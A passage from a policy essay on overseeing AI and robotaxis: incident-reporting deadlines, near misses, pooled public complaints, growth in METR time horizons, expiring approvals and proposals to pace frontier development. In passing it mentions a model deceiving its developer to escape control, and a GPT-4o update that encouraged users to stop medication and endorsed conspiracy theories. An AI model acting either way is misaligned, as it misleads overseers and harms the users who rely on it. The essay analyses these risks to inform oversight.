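An alarm based on incident counts depends on incident reports, and most of these come from the companies. Two state laws contain the main American reporting duties for frontier models. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53 already gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's law will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these duties with two of California's duties for robotaxis.

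| Duty | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| SB 53: critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police |
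| Robotaxi rules: police notices of traffic violations | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks the notice as urgent | California DMV |
| Robotaxi rules: cars that get stuck | Every quarter | California DMV |

Under SB 53, the public can't obtain the reports through a records request. Starting in 2027, it gets a yearly summary with the identifying details removed. Some secrecy is reasonable, but a council about to buy an agent would learn little from a summary that doesn't name the model. The office could name the product and the kind of failure, and leave out the method.

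A report due within 72 hours will often be incomplete and sometimes wrong. Fifteen days gives engineers time to find the cause, but it also gives the company time to polish its account, and meanwhile other companies may be exposed to the same fault without knowing. It is probably best to require a few lines within 72 hours and a full report later. Even a short deadline doesn't cover the time before the developer learns of an incident or decides that one has happened.

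### Near misses

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than injuries. If one freeway incursion in 50 injured a worker, a regulator that counted only injuries would miss an average of 49 warnings before the first injury. Near misses also show what prevented harm, such as an officer swerving in front of the car when the software didn't stop it.

Most reporting rules leave out near misses. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury, although it also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. August notes that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents wouldn't cover a harmless near miss, even in a high-risk system.

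California's robotaxi rules have a similar gap. A company with a deployment permit must report collisions, cars that get stuck and police notices. If a driverless car enters a closed lane and drives out again without hitting anything or being seen by an officer, the event fits none of these categories. The department can demand information about such an event, but only once it has heard about it. Its rules let it act on credible reports from the public, including material on public platforms, so a driver's video can start an inquiry.

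The state also stopped collecting one rough measure of near misses. Companies used to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, including when the driver took over as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these "disengagement" reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that companies will instead report takeovers caused by a system failure. The old figures were poor because a cautious driver made a car look worse. But under the new rule, a company could argue that misreading a row of cones isn't a system failure if every part of the car was working normally. The state would have done better to keep collecting reports of takeovers that probably prevented a crash, and to have an outside engineer check a sample.

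Companies have reasons to stay quiet about near misses, since a report can embarrass them or help someone sue. American aviation reduces this problem by letting people report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't punish pilots. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system could work for engineers at AI companies, as long as it didn't protect deliberate or repeated violations.

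The number of reports could also become unmanageable. August, who wants the law to set a fixed deadline for frontier developers to report incidents, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of them by late September 2026. No state office could read that many closely. Developers could report serious incidents individually and the rest as monthly counts by type, with the underlying records available for inspection.

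### Pooling reports from the public

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fault was easy to notice because it affected all kinds of users and made for funny or shocking posts. Reports of a fault that harms a small group in a less striking way might never spread.

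Their proposal, first published in June 2025, is a permanent channel through which anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience with it. An administrator pools the reports, looks for patterns over time, and acts when a pattern meets a condition. Pooling matters because 50 similar reports may reveal a fault that no test covered, even though one alone may mean little.

Dai and colleagues compare two American systems. The vaccine reporting system looks for side effects that appear more often than expected. When doctors noticed heart inflammation after Covid vaccination, analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the raised risk was mainly in younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Researchers have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or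 legislation based on such patterns. Their comparison may overstate the difference, because the bureau says complaints inform its enforcement work. Still, a system that settles complaints one at a time can easily miss what they have in common.

The choice of who monitors a system after release matters a great deal. A developer can fix a fault quickly but can also ignore or hide the findings. An outside group is more independent but can't change the system, and may run out of money. A buyer such as a hospital can't rewrite its note-taking software, but it can tell clinicians when not to rely on it. For robotaxis, the agency that issues the permits seems the best choice, because it can demand a car's records and restrict the service.

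False reports are a danger, since rival companies and drivers who fear losing work to robotaxis have a motive to invent incidents. The agency can ask for the time and place of each incident and check a sample of reports against the cars' records. Reports about a chatbot are harder to check, because a user can provoke a bad answer on purpose and leave the provocation out of the report.

Uneven reporting is harder to fix, because the agency can't see how many problems go unreported. Suppose robotaxis block 100 driveways in a district where residents report one problem in 10, and 300 in a district where they report one in 50. The agency will receive 10 reports from the first district and 6 from the second, and may send its inspectors to the wrong one. A phone line and forms in several languages would narrow the gap in reporting rates. The agency could also compare each district with its own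 past, or send observers to a few random streets to estimate how much goes unreported. Reports will also jump after a news story, so a rise in reports should trigger an investigation, not an automatic restriction on the service.

Dai and colleagues say they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The idea is promising but largely untested, and a city could try it cheaply with one robotaxi fleet.

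### Drift, silence and popular services

A system's use can drift from what anyone approved. Clerks who once read every draft payment may start approving them in batches, so the invoice agent is effectively paying by itself. California's list of seven changes covers some kinds of drift, but not an ordinary software update, even one that changes how the car drives on the same roads. A deployment permit also has no expiry date, so the department never has to review it for renewal. An overseer can check for drift by comparing a month of logs, including how long clerks spend on each approval, with the original conditions of use.

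Under-reporting makes a dangerous system look safe. The Californian rules usefully require a company to file its quarterly report even if no car got stuck, so it can be punished for falsely reporting that none did. The department can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, but it still needs another source to compare with the company's figures, such as a fire department's log of delays or the police notices.

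The hardest failure to prevent is a regulator's reluctance to stop a service that people like. Every week of operation adds passengers who have sold a car or planned a commute around the service and will complain loudly if it stops. A road worker who would be injured if it continued has no way of knowing to object. The DMV did act against Waymo, but the ban left the company's most popular service running. Stopping half a million trips a week would be a much harder decision.

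Regulators find it easier to act early when they can restrict part of a service, such as night driving or a single road type, because they have less to fear from being wrong. If they can only close the whole service, they will tend to wait until the evidence is overwhelming. The permit can also make a restriction take effect automatically when the alarm goes off, unless the head of the agency publishes a signed reason for waiving it. The public can then see when the agency decides not to act, although an official under pressure may still waive the restriction.

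An operator can also rehearse working without the agent. The finance department, for example, could switch the agent off for one day each quarter and pay its suppliers by hand. It would find out how long the work takes and whether the clerks still know how to do it, and the people in charge would be less afraid to switch the agent off when they needed to.

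## Keeping oversight in step with faster AI progress

The Snohomish County assembly took nearly ten weeks from its first session to its report, and AI models kept improving throughout. So an approval or recommendation can go out of date even when everyone does the work well and on time. One way to estimate how quickly this happens is to track the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

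### How fast time horizons grow

METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a horizon of H hours today will be about H × 2^(t/3.6) hours after t months.

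| Period | Months | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the Snohomish assembly's first session to its report | 2.2 | 1.5 times |
| Half a year | 6 | 3.2 times |
| From the county's vote for an assembly to the report | 12 | 10 times |
| One term in the US House of Representatives | 24 | 100 times |

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These figures imply a doubling time of just over four months, but METR changed the tasks in between. A tenfold rise would bring the horizon to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

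The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. An error of that size in the 3.6-month figure would put yearly growth between 8 and 13 times. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

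Forecasters have had trouble too. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

### What the measure leaves out

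A system that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for paying invoices. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times longer than Google's. The extrapolations are not METR's own measurements, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but a gap this large is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a description of what an agent can do in an office.

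The tasks are also weighted towards work that a computer can mark. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for right answers. This works best in programming and mathematics. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

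The same multiple of human time can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

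The doubling time could shorten because AI already speeds up AI research, or lengthen if computing power for experiments runs short. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up rules out the view that such a shortage would stop progress early. A shortage may still stop progress later.

For agents and frontier models, a tenfold increase in task horizon suggests that an approval may soon cover a system far more capable than the one people examined. The increase does not make a system ten times as dangerous, and it is irrelevant to how well a robotaxi brakes.

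### Approvals that expire

An approval can expire, unlike California's permits for driverless cars, so that the company has to apply again and show that its system still meets the conditions. An agency can choose the interval by deciding how much it will let the horizon grow between reviews. At the present rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so a yearly licence allows a tenfold rise. A ten-week review would have to begin less than ten months after the last approval to finish before that licence expires.

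Renewing every approval every few months would overwhelm a small agency, which would probably start approving applications unread. Fixed review dates also don't match how much a system has changed, since a library's book-recommending agent may hardly change in a year, while a vendor can replace the model inside a payment agent overnight. The law or contract could instead require a review when a system gains a particular ability, such as finding and exploiting security flaws without help, or when it gains access to new accounts.

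A rule that triggers a review at a set capability level depends on measuring that capability accurately. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had required a review at 24 hours, the developer could have argued that the model was below the threshold, and critics that it was above. The rule should therefore say how to treat uncertain estimates. For a system that could do serious harm, it makes sense to start the review when the upper end of the range reaches the threshold, and to keep an expiry date in case nobody notices a change.

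The effect of an approval's expiry matters as much as its date. Switching off a hospital's scheduling agent could hurt patients, and officials who know this will renew almost any approval. An expired approval could instead fall back to an earlier stage, in which the agent drafts the schedule and a person approves it. The hospital would keep working, and the agent's loss of autonomy would give the vendor enough reason to apply for renewal on time.

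### Deadlines with a default rule

Kornbluh wants AI law to give agencies firm deadlines, with default rules that apply if they miss them. The idea comes from hazardous waste law. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates. If the agency missed the final date, burying the remaining untreated waste would automatically become illegal. The agency finished its last set of standards in May 1990, just as the deadline arrived. Waste companies would normally have gained from delay, but this default gave them a reason to want the standards on time.

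If an agency is late in issuing standards, the strictness of the default rule that applies in the meantime determines who benefits from the delay. If developers may follow their own rules until the standards arrive, they have an incentive to slow the agency down with lawsuits and lobbying. If no new frontier model may launch until then, an administration could block all of them by not issuing the standards. A reasonable default might let developers release a new model only to a limited group of users, with outside testing, until the agency finishes the standards.

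Senator Mark Kelly's framework, as Kornbluh describes it, would give technical, health and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as American health officials set biosafety levels for laboratories. At the present rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would roughly triple in that time, so standards written around today's models would be out of date when issued. Hazard levels should last longer, because help with a biological weapon is dangerous whichever model provides it.

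A deadline also needs someone to enforce it. Kornbluh would let citizens sue to enforce the rules and let state attorneys general enforce federal ones. This matters more now that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The drawback is that companies could face contradictory rulings from different courts.

### Standing citizen panels

Snohomish County spent a year on its assembly, and most of that time went to preparation. A standing panel would avoid much of that. A city could draw 60 residents by lot, train them once, replace a third of them every four months, and call them in when an approval expires or a trigger is met.

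Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its members, chosen by lot, serve for 18 months and decide which subjects go to a new citizens' assembly. This separates the people who know the system from those who make the recommendations, which is useful because long-serving members may become friendly with officials, and lobbyists will learn who they are.

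A longer commitment would also make the panel less representative. Few of the people invited to the Swiss assembly were willing to give up even four days, and fewer would agree to a year. The city could pay members and ask them to serve only a few days in that year, but it should still check who declines.

Some oversight can't be sped up. Testing in snow has to wait for winter, courts have to hear both sides, and people need time to change their minds. If AI progress is too fast for even well-organised oversight, the alternative is to slow development or deployment.

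### Proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They were asking partly for the means to slow development, which would be needed whether or not anyone had yet decided to slow it.

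Dario Amodei joined them in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that safety work needed time to catch up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would combine risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban recursive self-improvement, according to Kornbluh.

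Other campaigners have gone to court. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings. Private plaintiffs under the state's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A victory would also bind only these five companies. But the case could force them to hand over documents, which would help overseers even if the nonprofits lose.

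Britain's proposal is diplomatic. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. It has four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
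- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these measures sets a pace, and G20 declarations aren't legally binding. The measures would still help with a slowdown, because governments can't agree to one unless they can check on developers. The timing is a problem because the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If leaders signed the compact at the end of 2027, horizons would have grown about tenfold by then. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times'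 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That seems a good argument for passing at least an incident-reporting law without waiting for the G20.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which it could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh reports in *AI* (2026). Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In his hypothetical scenario, runaway self-improvement takes six generations of models, so six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

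A simple calculation gives an upper limit on what a wait could achieve. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each generation of models, each generation brings the same improvement, and all work stops during the wait.

| Wait | Days per generation | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 14 days | 134 | 4.0 months | 8 times |
| 60 days | 180 | 5.4 months | 4.7 times |
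| 90 days | 210 | 6.3 months | 3.7 times |

The actual effect would be smaller, because staff and older models would continue the research. Even with a 90-day wait, horizons would therefore grow at least 3.7-fold a year, and overseers would still need approvals that expire and faster reviews. The wait might be more useful for what people learn during it, since 90 days is enough for outside testers to find a serious fault in a model before it has helped design its successor.

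### The race as a stag hunt

A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments likewise fear losing ground to each other. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, describe a race between companies inside a race between Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials argue against binding rules on the grounds that China would win, so the international race protects the domestic one from regulation.

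Landemore and Tang compare such a race to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if all of them keep their posts, but if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and takes the hare only for fear that somebody else will. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always does better by betraying the other.

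The table gives one player's payoff, in invented units.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 6 | 6 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 6 |

In the stag hunt, slowing down is the better choice if the player is more than 60% sure the rival will too, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. With five companies, each must be about 88% sure of every other one, because 0.88⁴ is about 0.6. Trust can therefore break down even among companies that all want to slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

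The two games differ only in what a player gains by racing while the rival holds back. Landemore and Tang think that being ahead for a while is worth less than slowing down together, because the race could end in disaster for the winner too. Whether a government agrees depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. If slowing down together is worth 10, and racing alone is worth 12 when all goes well and nothing after a disaster, then slowing down together is better only if the chance of disaster is above about 17%. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, the threshold drops below 2%.

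An AI slowdown is a stag hunt for a government that takes catastrophe seriously, because it would slow down if it trusted others to do the same. For a government that doesn't, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing ahead looks better whatever others do. According to Kornbluh, President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, which suggests that the administration thinks the prize is large or the risk is small. But Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Publishing convincing evidence of danger could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and may do more for a slowdown than appeals to trust.

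### A citizens' assembly as the witness

Landemore and Tang argue that where the race is a stag hunt, each side needs assurance that the others are cooperating, which requires verification and a witness everyone believes. They doubt that evaluators can reassure a rival government when the companies engage them and set the thresholds they use. METR's report on Anthropic supports this doubt, because its redactions would prevent a Chinese official from checking most of the important evidence. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness, independent of both the companies and national governments.

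Governments may not accept a global assembly. If its 100 members reflected the world's population, about 17 would be Chinese, 18 Indian and 4 American. American politicians would object to having only 4, and some Chinese members might fear punishment for criticising their government. Organisers could give the United States and China equal numbers because they lead in AI, but then the assembly would no longer reflect the world's population.

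The history of arms control also suggests that rivals prefer to inspect each other directly. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's sites rather than leaving the job to neutral citizens. Lay members could not tell from a data centre's records whether a company was secretly training a model, so they would depend on experts in any case.

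An assembly could more plausibly judge questions of value, such as what chance of catastrophe is acceptable and whether inspectors had answered its questions openly, while technical teams from both countries did the inspecting. Such a body can meet: a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lot presented its views at the 2021 climate summit, though no government had promised to follow them. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to build global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. In September it was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies, a much smaller task than monitoring a deal between superpowers.

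A deal in a true stag hunt wouldn't need outside enforcement, because every player knows that its rivals will start racing again if they see it cheat. That threat is weak if a few months of cheating could give one player a decisive lead. Governments would then need penalties they could impose quickly, such as cutting off the supply of advanced chips, and domestic laws to bind their own companies. An assembly can't impose those penalties or pass those laws, but its findings could embarrass elected leaders who fail to act.

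### Rivalry, capture and lost benefits

Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants to combine slower development with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the overall plan is inadequate but agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow precautions. That argument holds only while the lead is longer than the delay, and outsiders can't measure the lead well when leading labs keep their best models private. Export controls may lengthen the lead, but they also give China less reason to believe in a shared slowdown.

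David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Sacks had already called the alarm about AI a political ploy by major players, according to Hallas (2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Critics who want more regulation also distrust Amodei. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself.

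The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. But a company's motive doesn't show whether a rule is good. A waiting period for the strongest models would mostly bind the few companies able to build them. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability and says states should be free to go further in most areas, positions that a company seeking protection wouldn't usually take. However, Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws, so legislators should judge the final text. They should also set the length of the waiting period themselves, because Anthropic can drop its own 14-day promise at any time.

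Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes seriously the harm that delay does to patients. The proposed waiting period would harm them less than a general pause, since doctors and biologists could use the new model while AI researchers waited. It would still postpone any benefits to patients from the model's successor.

### Emergency powers

A power to stop dangerous training has to work quickly, which makes it easy to abuse. The export-control order against Anthropic in June, for example, needed no judge's approval. An administration with a permanent power of that kind could use it against a company that had criticised the president, or spare one that had donated to a campaign the administration supported.

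An expiry date on an emergency power helps only if the person who holds that power can't renew it alone. American presidents can extend a national emergency every year by publishing a notice, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. An emergency order against an AI model could lapse after, say, 30 days unless a court upheld it, and the underlying power could lapse after two years unless Congress voted to renew it. The government would have to publish its reasons at once, leaving out only details that would help an attacker, and show the full evidence to the judge and to a committee that includes opposition members.

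A lapse is also risky, because a deadlocked Congress could let the power expire just when a model needed to be stopped. If a court has already begun a hearing on an order against a particular model, that order could stay in force until the hearing ends. But the general power should expire unless Congress votes to renew it, since legislators who think it necessary have two years to do so.
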